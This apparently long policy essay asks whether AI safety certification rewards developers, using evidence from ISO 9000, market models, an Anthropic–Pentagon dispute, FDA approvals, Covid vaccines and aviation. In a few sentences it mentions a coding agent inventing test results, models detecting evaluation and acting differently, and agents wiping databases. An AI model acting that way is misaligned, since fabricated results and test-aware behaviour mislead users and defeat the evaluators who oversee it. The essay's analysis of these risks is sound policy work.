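| Measure | Mean difference | Median difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income as a share of assets | +3.9 points | +2.6 points | Yes |
| Production costs as a share of sales | −3.3 points | −2.1 points | Yes |
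| Growth in sales | +22 points | +5 points | No |

The first result is large, since these firms began with operating income of about 16% of assets. It is also fairly robust. Corbett and his co-authors chose the comparison firms in six ways, and the mean gain was significant each time, though it ranged from 2.3 to 9 points.

It's less clear that customers were responsible. Profits rose mainly as production costs fell relative to sales, which suggests that writing down procedures helped firms waste less, although the ratio would also fall if certified firms could charge more. Much of the gain had arrived by the end of the year of certification, before most buyers had much time to react. The difference in sales isn't significant over the full period, but it is significant in most tests that measure from one year before certification, with a median difference of 12 points.

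*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies and found that those adopting the standard were much more likely to survive and had faster sales growth. This is better evidence that customers reward certification, but firms choose whether to seek it, and well-run firms may be more likely to. Corbett and colleagues cite a Basque study in which the more profitable firms sought certificates but did not become more profitable as a result. They also cite studies in Brazil and Spain that found no effect.

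Other research has found that American firms that exported more to Europe were more likely to seek certification, as we would expect if distant customers wanted proof of quality. It has also found that small firms' share prices rose when they announced their first certificate, while larger firms' share prices did not react. Investors and customers presumably learn less from a certificate when they already know the company well. If the same is true in AI, a start-up has more to gain from certification than OpenAI or Google does.

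ISO 9000 is also about quality, which customers experience for themselves. Some research suggests that certified firms polluted less too, so a process standard can protect outsiders as a by-product. But nobody bought the certificate for that reason.

### Whose losses will a buyer pay to prevent?

Suppose certification cuts an AI agent's annual chance of wiping its customer's database from 2% to 1%. If losing the database would cost the customer $500,000, the certified agent is worth an extra $5,000 a year to that customer.

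If certification also makes a model less likely to help a terrorist, customers will pay almost nothing extra for that benefit. A terrorist can still use an uncertified model, so even a public-spirited customer hardly reduces the danger by switching to a certified one.

Many harms fall partly on the buyer and partly on others. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The advice harms the traveller first, but it also damages the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay for a safer chatbot.

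In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The provider does some safety training, the firms negotiate a fee and do further training of their own, and then they compete for customers. Accidents cost the firms money but not the provider. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/n^β,

where n is the amount of safety training behind its version of the model, b measures how much accidents cost the firm, and β measures how quickly more training reduces them. If each unit of training costs λ, and A is the profit a firm gains per unit of cost saved, the firm wants

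n = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

A includes the sales that a safer firm takes from its rivals. The firm gains those sales but the industry as a whole does not, so the firms overinvest in the sense that together they would earn more if they all did less safety training. The table applies Tsoy's formulas, with β = 1, to firms that sell moderately similar products and do some of the training themselves.

| Number of firms | Safety training behind each firm's model (two firms = 100) | Compared with the level that maximises the industry's profit | Compared with the best level for the industry and its customers |
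|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 15% more | 13% less |
| 5 | 83 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 10 | 67 | Twice as much | 3% more |

The word "overinvest" is therefore easy to misread, because with two or five firms the market still provides less safety than would be best for firms and customers together. The last column doesn't count the harm that accidents do to customers. More competition also reduces the safety training behind each firm's model, because each firm sells less and so saves less by avoiding accidents.

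The provider, by contrast, does too little training, because its training helps every firm but it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, and its training transfers moderately well to the firms' tasks (½ on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). It then does about a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would gain by paying it to do more, but each negotiates separately and none wants to pay for the others.

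A moderate compulsory minimum for the provider would raise the industry's total profit in this case. It wouldn't make the firms' models safer, because each firm would cut its own training to match. Safety would rise only if the minimum were high enough to replace the firms' training altogether. But the provider would earn less, so its customers have more reason to ask for the rule than it does. A very strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market.

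Tsoy's model has only one main provider, so it doesn't cover races between frontier developers, and it leaves out catastrophic risks. It also includes a simple version of the problem of outsiders, because if firms lose nothing from accidents, b is zero and the formula gives no extra safety training.

### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic's "Race to the Top" depends partly on customers. If a developer can be safe and still lead the market, rivals should copy it to avoid losing business. This is plausible for faults that customers notice. A business will complain if its coding agent invents test results, and the first developer to fix the problem will win some of its rivals' customers. OpenAI had this kind of commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

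The record is weaker for precautions that customers can't see. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and other frontier developers later published similar ones, though Meta took until February 2025. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that the resemblance doesn't prove Anthropic's influence, since pressure from regulators could also explain it. Meta's timing fits that explanation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it and other companies promised governments a framework by the next summit, in February 2025.

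Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in February 2026, which is also evidence against a strong version of the claim that buyers reward safety. If enough customers had chosen Anthropic because of that promise, the company would have had a commercial reason to keep it.

### The Pentagon dispute

In the same month, Anthropic lost business for keeping a different restriction. It refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with the company, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported.

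The order put a $200 million contract at risk, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic warned that the wider damage could reach billions of dollars (Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* gives both sides' arguments).

Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic in March, but in April an appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). Lin ruled in August that the designation was unlawful, but a Pentagon official said on 3 September that it still applied, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

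Anthropic's limits mostly protected outsiders, such as the people whom the government might have watched. The Pentagon saw them as a defect in the product, and argued that private companies should not restrict military operations. For this customer, then, a safety measure lowered the value of the model. (Anthropic also argued that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, which is a risk to the buyer as well.)

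Only part of Anthropic's loss was an ordinary response from a buyer, though. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* noted in March that the Pentagon could still find other contractors whatever the court decided, a risk for any company that refuses a customer's terms. Forbidding other companies to deal with Anthropic went much further, and Lin called it an attempt to "punish and retaliate against government critics". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, so the model still had some value to the military despite the limits.

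Some consumers seem to have liked Anthropic's refusal. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, reported that Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the following days. This is weak evidence that people will pay for safety, because the app is free to download and the dispute gave Anthropic a lot of publicity. These people were also not responding to a certificate, since Anthropic had already held one for over a year.

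### Creating a reward by law

Where buyers won't pay to protect strangers, the law can make developers liable for harming them. Insurers can then reward certification with lower premiums. If certified developers have a 1% chance each year of a $100 million claim and others have a 2% chance, an insurer can charge the certified ones about $1 million less a year. To justify the discount, the insurer needs evidence that certification predicts fewer claims. It has no reason to offer a discount for preventing harms that nobody can sue over, or losses far beyond what the policy covers.

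Ball would use liability differently, by protecting certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. In the two-firm game, a firm that skipped its tests expected to lose 15 to accidents. If 12 of that came from misuse lawsuits, it would pay up to 12 for certification. A developer that expected to win those lawsuits, or never to face them, would pay much less.

The protection also gives certified developers less reason to do more than their certifier requires. An uncertified developer loses money if a customer uses its model to hurt someone, while a certified one may lose nothing. How careful certified developers are therefore depends largely on the certifier's standard, which Ball says should demand more care than the law ordinarily does. Ball would let several certifiers compete, with safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to win business.

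Ball would certify the company instead of each model, partly because developers now adjust their models almost every week. Unlike under a rule about sales, the certifier could also look at models that the company uses only internally. But a company that already had its certificate would gain no extra protection by finishing the tests on its next model before a rival did.

Tax credits could reward customers as well as developers. Arbel (2026) suggests in *Catalytic Regulation* that a business might get back 10% of what it spends on certified AI. A customer spending $1 million a year would save $100,000 by choosing the certified model, which gives it a reason to do so even if it doesn't care about safety. The first developer to qualify would have a price advantage until its rivals caught up, and the argument that safety standards help developers compete depends on this kind of advantage. Foreign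 developers that wanted American customers would have the same reason to qualify.

The difficulty is deciding what to certify. Arbel wants the certificate to cover properties that markets don't fully price, including resistance to deceptive behavior and safeguards against misuse, but accepts that nobody has a complete set of criteria. Arbel proposes starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. Frontier developers release models more often than that, so a new model could be on sale before the criteria are updated to cover it.

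Arbel would also give developers a tax credit for safety research. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had then secured, but according to Arbel, the team received only 1 to 2%. A credit might shift such decisions slightly. However, companies could also claim it for reliability work they would have done anyway to please their customers. Arbel argues that a modest credit wouldn't justify elaborate schemes to disguise other research as safety work, but claiming it for reliability work wouldn't require an elaborate scheme.

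Governments are large customers, and Arbel proposes that developers that lead on safety get priority in federal contracts and faster security clearances. The Pentagon dispute shows that federal purchasing matters, but it also shows a risk in this proposal. Officials would decide which developers counted as safety leaders, and in 2026 they were punishing one developer for limits it considered part of being safe.

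Brookings recommends incentives for reaching higher tiers of a standard, an idea it takes from cybersecurity. A certificate stops distinguishing companies once they all have it, but with tiers, a developer could still get ahead by reaching the next level. However, unless the top tiers measured protection for people other than customers, developers would probably compete hardest on reliability, which their customers already pay for.

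## What do medicines and medical devices show?

American drug companies have worked under an approval rule since 1938, so medicines offer a long record of how firms compete when a regulator can keep their products off the market. In Noema, Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute argues that the rule turned a race to the bottom into a race to the top, because companies could no longer gain by skipping tests. Javorsky concedes that when the standard is low, many companies aim only to meet it, often with near-copies of existing drugs. Economists have mostly studied how many good drugs arrive late or never.

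### The path to approval

A drug company begins with laboratory and animal tests. It then sends the FDA a plan for human trials and may start them after 30 days unless the agency objects. The figures below are typical, but individual drugs vary widely.

| Stage | Question | People tested | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Is the drug safe enough to try in people? | None | One to several years |
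| Phase 1 | What dose can people tolerate? | 20 to 100 | Several months |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work, and what are the side effects? | Up to several hundred | Several months to two years |
| Phase 3 | Does it work better than a placebo or an existing treatment? | Several hundred to several thousand | One to four years |
| FDA review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | None | Six months to a year |

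In Phase 3, researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug or the alternative, so a large difference in results is unlikely to have another cause. About nine in ten drugs that enter Phase 1 are never approved.

The FDA's review is a small part of the wait. In 2008 the agency was promising to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or within six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Gathering the evidence takes years, for new medical devices as well as for drugs. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) found that the main trial lasted a median of three years for 27 devices that the FDA had given priority.

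According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, companies took a couple of years to develop a drug in the early 1960s, but most of a decade by 1976. Critics blamed the slowdown on a law that Congress passed in 1962.

### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Before Congress amended the drug law in 1962, a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. The amendments also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over how companies ran their trials. Congress acted after thalidomide, a sleeping pill, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law.

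Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many new drugs companies would have launched without the amendments. Peltzman assumed that companies want a certain stock of drug formulas, N\*, which grows with the market for medicines. Each year they close a share k of the gap between that stock and the formulas they already have, N. The number of new drugs in a year is then

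n = k(N\* − N).

Peltzman fitted this equation to the years 1948 to 1962, using prescriptions and spending on doctors to represent the size of the market. Companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year, and the equation matched the period's ups and downs well. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 new chemical entities a year, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before. Companies launched about 16 a year. Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

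Britain is a useful comparison because it did not pass the same law. The United States got 1.13 new drugs for every one in Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 in 1966–71. If that ratio would have stayed the same without the law, the law reduced the number of new American drugs by 54%, compared with 66% in Peltzman's forecast for those years. Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the reduction, since British firms also sold in America and dropped some drugs because of the American rules.

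Peltzman concluded that most of the drugs missing from the market were not useless, and that patients lost far more from the absence of effective drugs than they saved by avoiding ineffective ones. He found that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, put his estimate of the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year.

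The study is also evidence against the idea that approval enlarges a market by giving buyers confidence, because companies launched less than half as many drugs after the amendments. Peltzman raised that idea in a footnote. Doctors might value independent evaluations that no private firm could profitably supply. If the amendments therefore raised demand by more than the cost of complying, companies would launch more drugs.

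There are good reasons to doubt the size of the estimate, though. It rests on an eight-year forecast made from only fifteen years of data. Thalidomide would presumably have made companies, doctors and officials more cautious even without a new law. Chemists may also have been running out of easy discoveries. Noema reports that approvals per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and a single law can't explain a sixty-year decline.

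Peltzman's article also doesn't measure the effect of a safety rule, because the 1962 amendments mainly added a test of effectiveness. In 1959, when the FDA could already refuse an unsafe drug, companies launched 63 new chemical entities, the most in any year since the war. Most proposals for AI are closer to the rule in force in 1959 than to the 1962 rule, since they deal with whether a model is dangerous and leave customers to judge whether it is useful. Proving that a model is safe may also take a lot of evidence, but Peltzman's figures don't show that a safety rule halves the number of new products.

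### A hurried regulator

In 1992, Congress responded to complaints about delay by requiring drug companies to pay fees towards the cost of reviewing their applications. In return, the FDA would aim to decide by a deadline. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter suspected that the deadlines made reviewers less careful. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study comparing drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or later received a boxed warning, the strongest warning on an American drug label.

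The FDA said it could not reproduce the study's numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter then admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had "missed a whole bunch" as well, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The table compares the study's figures with those the FDA released.

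| Share of drugs with a later problem | Approved just before a deadline | Approved at other times |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, either problem | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected study, either problem | 15% | 5% |
| FDA data, withdrawn for safety | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| FDA data, new boxed warning | 11.4% | 8.4% |
| FDA data, either problem | 15% | 10% |

The last row counts each drug on the FDA's two lists once, which gives 13 of the 88 deadline drugs and 23 of the 226 others. The FDA's lists agree with the corrected study about the deadline drugs but contain about twice as many problems among the others. The FDA found neither of its own differences statistically significant, and with so few drugs, the combined gap could easily be due to chance too.

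Better evidence comes from unwritten deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals surge at the end of the month, before holidays and especially in December, as regulators finish pending work. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of hospitalizations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. A drug's side effects have no obvious connection with the calendar, so hurried reviewers probably missed something or asked for less evidence.

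The companies had all completed the trials that the law required. The approval rule had stopped them from skipping tests to save time, but the reviewers were now in a hurry. By 2008, fees from drug makers covered about half the cost of those reviews. An AI regulator that depended on developers' fees and promised them quick decisions might come under similar pressure, so banning the sale of untested products does not remove every reason to rush.

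### Going first with a new device

Companies will compete to pass a test first only if the first to apply has a reasonable chance of getting approval first. Earlier research on drugs found that early applicants had an advantage with the regulator, but Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found the opposite for medical devices. The first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the company that followed it.

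Those figures imply a wait of about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for the follower. A rival that applied six months after the pioneer and waited 21 months would reach the market a month before it. A rival that close behind might not save the full seven months, because part of the saving probably comes from the pioneer's review already being finished. In the two-firm game, a shorter wait for the follower would reduce the reward of 40 for passing first, or even give it to the slower firm.

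Devices that used newer technology did not generally take longer to approve. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, which summarizes an earlier version of Stern's work, attributes delays to companies being unsure which data to collect and the FDA being unsure how to judge them. After the FDA published guidance on nine types of device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

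FDA guidance could come very late. In 2002, companies first applied to sell drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release a medicine. The FDA published its criteria in 2008, when five makers had already applied and four had approval, according to MedWrench's *Two Eminent Reasons to Speed Device Approvals*.

Frontier models are more like devices than drugs in this respect. Regulators have decades of precedent for medicines, which are fairly similar to one another, but little experience of deciding how much testing is enough for an AI agent. The first developer to apply would probably spend months helping the regulator work that out, and its rivals would benefit. Publishing the criteria before anyone applies would remove much of this disadvantage, but would also make it easier to train a model for the test.

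Economists have reached different conclusions about how strict device rules should be. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the United States with the European Union, which required less testing. They estimated that American policy was close to the best balance between informing buyers and avoiding delays, and that Europe would gain from more testing. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that when the FDA relaxed its rules for certain established types of device, companies developed more and better technologies, new firms entered the market and prices fell.

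Both studies could be right, because Rogers studied established products, whose risks the FDA presumably understood well enough to relax its rules. Together, the studies suggest starting with demanding tests and dropping those that prove unnecessary, which is easier if products change slowly.

### A legal prize for the first generic

Since 1984, American law has rewarded the first company that applies to sell a generic copy of a drug and challenges the original's patents. For 180 days after that company starts selling its generic, the FDA cannot approve later applications that include the same kind of challenge.

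Suppose a pack costs $10 to make and sells for $60 while there is one generic, but for $15 once there are many. A company that sells a million packs in those six months earns $50 million instead of $5 million. Companies wanted the six months enough to queue outside the FDA's offices to file first. In 2003 the agency began to let companies that applied on the same day share them.

This is a clear case of a law creating a first-mover advantage among companies that all have to meet a standard. But the prize goes to the first company to file an adequate application, even if another would be ready to sell sooner. So some makers of original drugs paid the first generic company to delay its launch, which could hold up the others too. Congress later added ways for a company to forfeit the prize, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that paying a generic company to delay can break competition law.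 A similar prize for AI would work better if it went to the first company to meet the standard and expired if that company did not release its model.

Generic drug companies also face an unusually simple test. They mainly have to show that their product contains the same active ingredient and delivers it into the blood at the same rate, because the original maker has already run the large trials. An AI developer can't show that a new model is safe by proving it equivalent to an old one, since a new model is usually meant to do more.

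### The race for a Covid-19 vaccine

In 2020, many companies tried to get Covid-19 vaccines through the same test as fast as they could. Some governments allowed vaccines to be used before the results were in. BGR reported that Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine in August, before the final trial, and that China cleared three vaccines for some groups of people while their trials continued. The Trump administration also reportedly wanted to authorise a vaccine before the November election.

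On 8 September 2020, nine companies jointly pledged to seek approval or emergency authorisation for their COVID-19 vaccines only after showing safety and efficacy in a Phase 3 trial (Merck, *Biopharma Leaders Unite to Stand with Science*, 2020; Dyer, 2020). AI companies make voluntary promises too, but this one was much easier to check, because rivals would almost certainly notice a company applying to the FDA and vaccinating the public. The pledge also required little extra of the companies, because the FDA was already asking for that evidence. It mostly protected them against the risk that the public might refuse a vaccine that looked rushed.

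The FDA wanted a vaccine to be at least 50% effective, a threshold it set in June and later dropped, as Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* notes. Efficacy is the proportion by which a vaccine reduces the risk of disease. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial, which gave the vaccine to half of its roughly 43,000 volunteers, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill. The efficacy was therefore

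1 − 8/162 = 95%.

In October the FDA added that companies should follow their volunteers for a median of at least two months after vaccination. It also wanted safety data on more than 3,000 vaccinated people, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry Backs Clear FDA Standards for COVID Vaccine Authorization* (2020). RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) describes how the White House had reportedly blocked the stricter guidance. The industry supported the FDA, even though companies wanted to sell quickly and the rules delayed them all, making a vaccine before the election very unlikely.

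The table shows when the FDA authorised each vaccine for emergency use and the worldwide sales its maker reported for 2021 (Pfizer's figure leaves out BioNTech's own sales).

| Vaccine | US authorisation | Sales in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | 11 December 2020 | $37 billion |
| Moderna | 18 December 2020 | $18 billion |
| Johnson & Johnson | 27 February 2021 | $2.4 billion |
| Novavax | 13 July 2022 | Almost none |

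The companies that passed first sold the most, but timing was only one of the reasons. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were also the most effective in trials, at about 95% and 94%, compared with about 66% for Johnson & Johnson's single dose. Johnson & Johnson had promised not to profit from its vaccine during the emergency, and had trouble manufacturing it. Pfizer's one-week lead can't explain why it sold twice as much as Moderna, a much smaller company that had never brought a product to market.

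Governments made the reward for authorisation unusually certain. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of the Pfizer vaccine if the FDA authorised it. Pfizer knew what it had to prove and who would buy the vaccine if it did. No AI developer has a similar order for a model that passes a safety test.

The follow-up rule seems to have delayed Pfizer's application by a couple of weeks. The company announced on 9 November that its vaccine worked, and applied on 20 November, once enough volunteers had passed the two-month mark. The FDA then took three weeks to decide. Covid was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day by December, so even this short delay was harmful, although supplies were so limited at first that an earlier start would have protected fewer people than the death toll suggests. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that accelerating approval in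 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits, which implies that the usual timetable would have been disastrous.

The FDA defended the wait by arguing that it made people more willing to be vaccinated. Krause and Gruber (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, argued that confidence would depend on the rigour of the criteria, including the length of follow-up. The record of the early vaccines gives this some support. Sputnik V's developers later reported 92% efficacy, but outside scientists questioned the data, and many Russians declined to take the vaccine. The European Union's regulator did not approve it during the pandemic, so its four-month head start did not get it into the European market.

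A company with a large protected market at home can do well without meeting the strictest standard first. Sinovac, one of the Chinese vaccine makers that benefited from early clearance, reported about $19 billion in sales in 2021, slightly more than Moderna. Most of those sales came after it had trial results, and China had not approved the American vaccines.

### Faster review by voucher

The FDA has since tried to make review itself much faster. In June 2025 it announced national priority vouchers, promising a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. To qualify, a drug had to serve a national priority, such as meeting a large medical need, lowering costs or moving production to the United States. Companies could send in parts of an application as they finished them, and senior officials met with the reviewers to discuss each drug. The legal standard for approval did not change,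 according to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*.

*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. A regulator can evidently cut review times sharply when it gives a few applications special attention, but it is unclear whether it can do so for all of them. Eight months is also a modest saving for a drug that took most of a decade to develop.

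It is too soon to tell whether the fast reviews missed anything. Avandia, a diabetes drug that the FDA approved in 1999 after a six-month review, did not get a new boxed warning until 2007. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's office for new drugs, called the one-to-two-month timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*.

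Critics also complained of secrecy in the choice of winners and suspected that it favoured companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering prices. Reuters reported on 12 November that the FDA had shelved the programme after Commissioner Marty Makary left in May. The health department denies this, but the agency has awarded no vouchers since then. If an AI regulator offered faster reviews, developers would have a reason to compete for them, but they would compete on safety only if safety determined who received them.

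### Which of these features does AI have?

Drug approval works as well as it does because researchers can usually measure the outcome they care about, such as how many people catch Covid or die of a heart attack. AI developers can count some failures too, such as how often an agent deletes the wrong file. But the failures that worry regulators most are rare, and for these a clean test record is weaker evidence of safety than one might expect. If a harm occurs with probability p on each occasion, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000.

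Vaccine trials have the same limitation. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in a few people per million, and doctors discovered it only after millions had been vaccinated. The FDA could then pause the vaccinations. A model might receive a billion requests in a day, and one success by a person trying to build a weapon could be too many.

AI testing need not take as long as a Phase 3 trial, which would last longer than most frontier models stay on the market. A developer can run thousands of tests in a day and repeat them with small changes, while a drug company has to wait for patients to fall ill or recover.

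A fast test is useful only if it predicts what happens after release. The pill in a drug trial is chemically the same as the one pharmacies sell, and being tested doesn't change how it works. An AI model, however, may detect that it is being tested and act differently. Developers also update models after launch, customers connect them to new tools, and attackers keep looking for ways around the safeguards. Drugs are approved for particular uses, while people use a general model for almost anything.

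Drug rules also apply mainly at the point of sale, because an unapproved drug in a company's laboratory endangers few people outside its trials. But an AI model can harm outsiders before anyone sells it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

Patents make it easier for drug companies to wait for approval. A drug patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies can often recover some of the patent time they lose to trials and review. European device makers can't recover this time, according to the review *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. It cites an economic model in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort by about 13%. A frontier AI developer's lead over its rivals rests mostly on secrecy and speed, and may last only months. If rivals can catch up while it waits for a decision, it gains little by passing first, unless the regulator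 reviews applications strictly in order or the law adds a period of exclusivity like the one for generic drugs.

The FDA can also refuse to approve a drug. In 1960, its reviewer Frances Kelsey blocked thalidomide because the company had not supplied adequate evidence that it was safe, though she did not yet know that it caused birth defects. She held out through dozens of visits from the drug's American distributor. No American agency has a general power to block frontier models. Congress could create that power with a single law, but reviewers would still need to know what counts as adequate evidence for an AI model.

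## What does aviation show?

Flying is extremely safe. Airliners had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Airbus and Boeing achieved this while competing hard for the same airlines.

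### How an aircraft gets its certificate

No American airline can carry passengers in a new aircraft model until the FAA has issued a type certificate, which is a finding that the design meets the safety rules. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one, for example by calculation, ground test or test flight. The manufacturer then produces this evidence and the FAA checks it. Certifying a large aircraft takes about five years.

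The more harm a failure could do, the rarer the manufacturer must show it to be.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | The crew has much more work, or a smaller margin of safety | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | A few people suffer serious or fatal injuries | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | The aircraft crashes, usually with many deaths | Once in a billion flight hours |

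Confirming the last figure by flying would take about three billion hours without a failure, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 hours. A system that acts on one sensor will go wrong about that often. If the system acts only when two independent sensors agree, both have to fail in the same hour for it to go wrong, which would happen about once in ten billion hours. AI developers can't do this calculation, because a model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and two copies of it will tend to make the same mistake.

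The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check everything itself. American law lets it delegate some of the checking to qualified people outside the agency. At Boeing, those people are company employees, but they are supposed to act for the FAA when they approve a design or a test. Most countries' regulators delegate in a similar way. The arrangement falls between outside certification and a company testing its own product.

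### Hunt's study of AI in aviation

*The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, a 2020 report by Will Hunt of the University of California, Berkeley, examined whether competition was pushing aviation companies to adopt AI before it was safe. Hunt interviewed people in the industry and studied how companies were using automation, and found little evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a slow race to the top. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, explains that companies were using AI to plan routes, support decisions and predict maintenance needs, but not to fly the aircraft. Makers of military aircraft systems were even more cautious.

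The industry was tempted to move faster because airlines have thin profit margins and automation could save them money. Hunt attributes the industry's restraint partly to the amount of evidence regulators demand, and partly to the fact that a crash costs the manufacturer a fortune and frightens passengers away from all airlines. Companies therefore invest in testing without being told to, and are unusually open with one another about their mistakes. They were also waiting for regulators to decide how companies could show that an AI system was safe enough to fly with.

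Aircraft makers try not to compete on safety, so this mechanism differs from the one in the standards-as-advantage argument. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus retracted it. The industry looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms restrain themselves because a disaster would hurt them all. AI companies have this reason for restraint only with the largest disasters.

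Hunt relied heavily on insiders, who have reasons to describe their industry as careful, and we can't observe how the same companies would behave without the FAA. The race to the top has also been very slow. Five years after Hunt wrote, Hayes and Skogstad (2025) reported in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos* that aviation still allowed AI only in tasks unrelated to safety and banned machine learning during flight operations. That may well be the right policy, but it gives companies little reason to compete to certify a machine-learning system for the cockpit, because nobody knows what standard the system would have to meet.

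### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after the model had received its type certificate. The software behind both crashes was ordinary automation rather than machine learning. The fullest account of how that software got through certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting some 600,000 pages of records.

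In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing short-haul jet with new engines that made it up to 15% more fuel-efficient. Boeing first planned to respond with an entirely new aircraft towards the end of the decade. In January 2011, the head of its airliner business told employees that customers had "a real hard time understanding" why putting new engines on an old aircraft made sense. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of jets from Airbus. By August, Boeing had launched the 737 MAX, a new version of a 1960s design. One analyst estimated that new engines for the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

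Competition clearly changed Boeing's decision, because Boeing had a different plan until its rival threatened to take a major customer. The evidence that competition shortened OpenAI's tests of o3 is weaker.

The rules for certifying aircraft also favoured updating the old design. A manufacturer that modifies a certified aircraft has to reassess the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect, but can leave the rest as it was. Some of the design rules for the MAX dated from 1967. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to exempt the MAX from a rule on crew alerts, on grounds of cost and practicality. The 737 is Boeing's only airliner without a system that helps pilots decide which of several simultaneous warnings to deal with first.

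A company in a hurry therefore has a reason to keep modifying an old design. AI regulators would likewise have to decide how much a developer can change an approved model before it needs new approval.

### How the flaw got through

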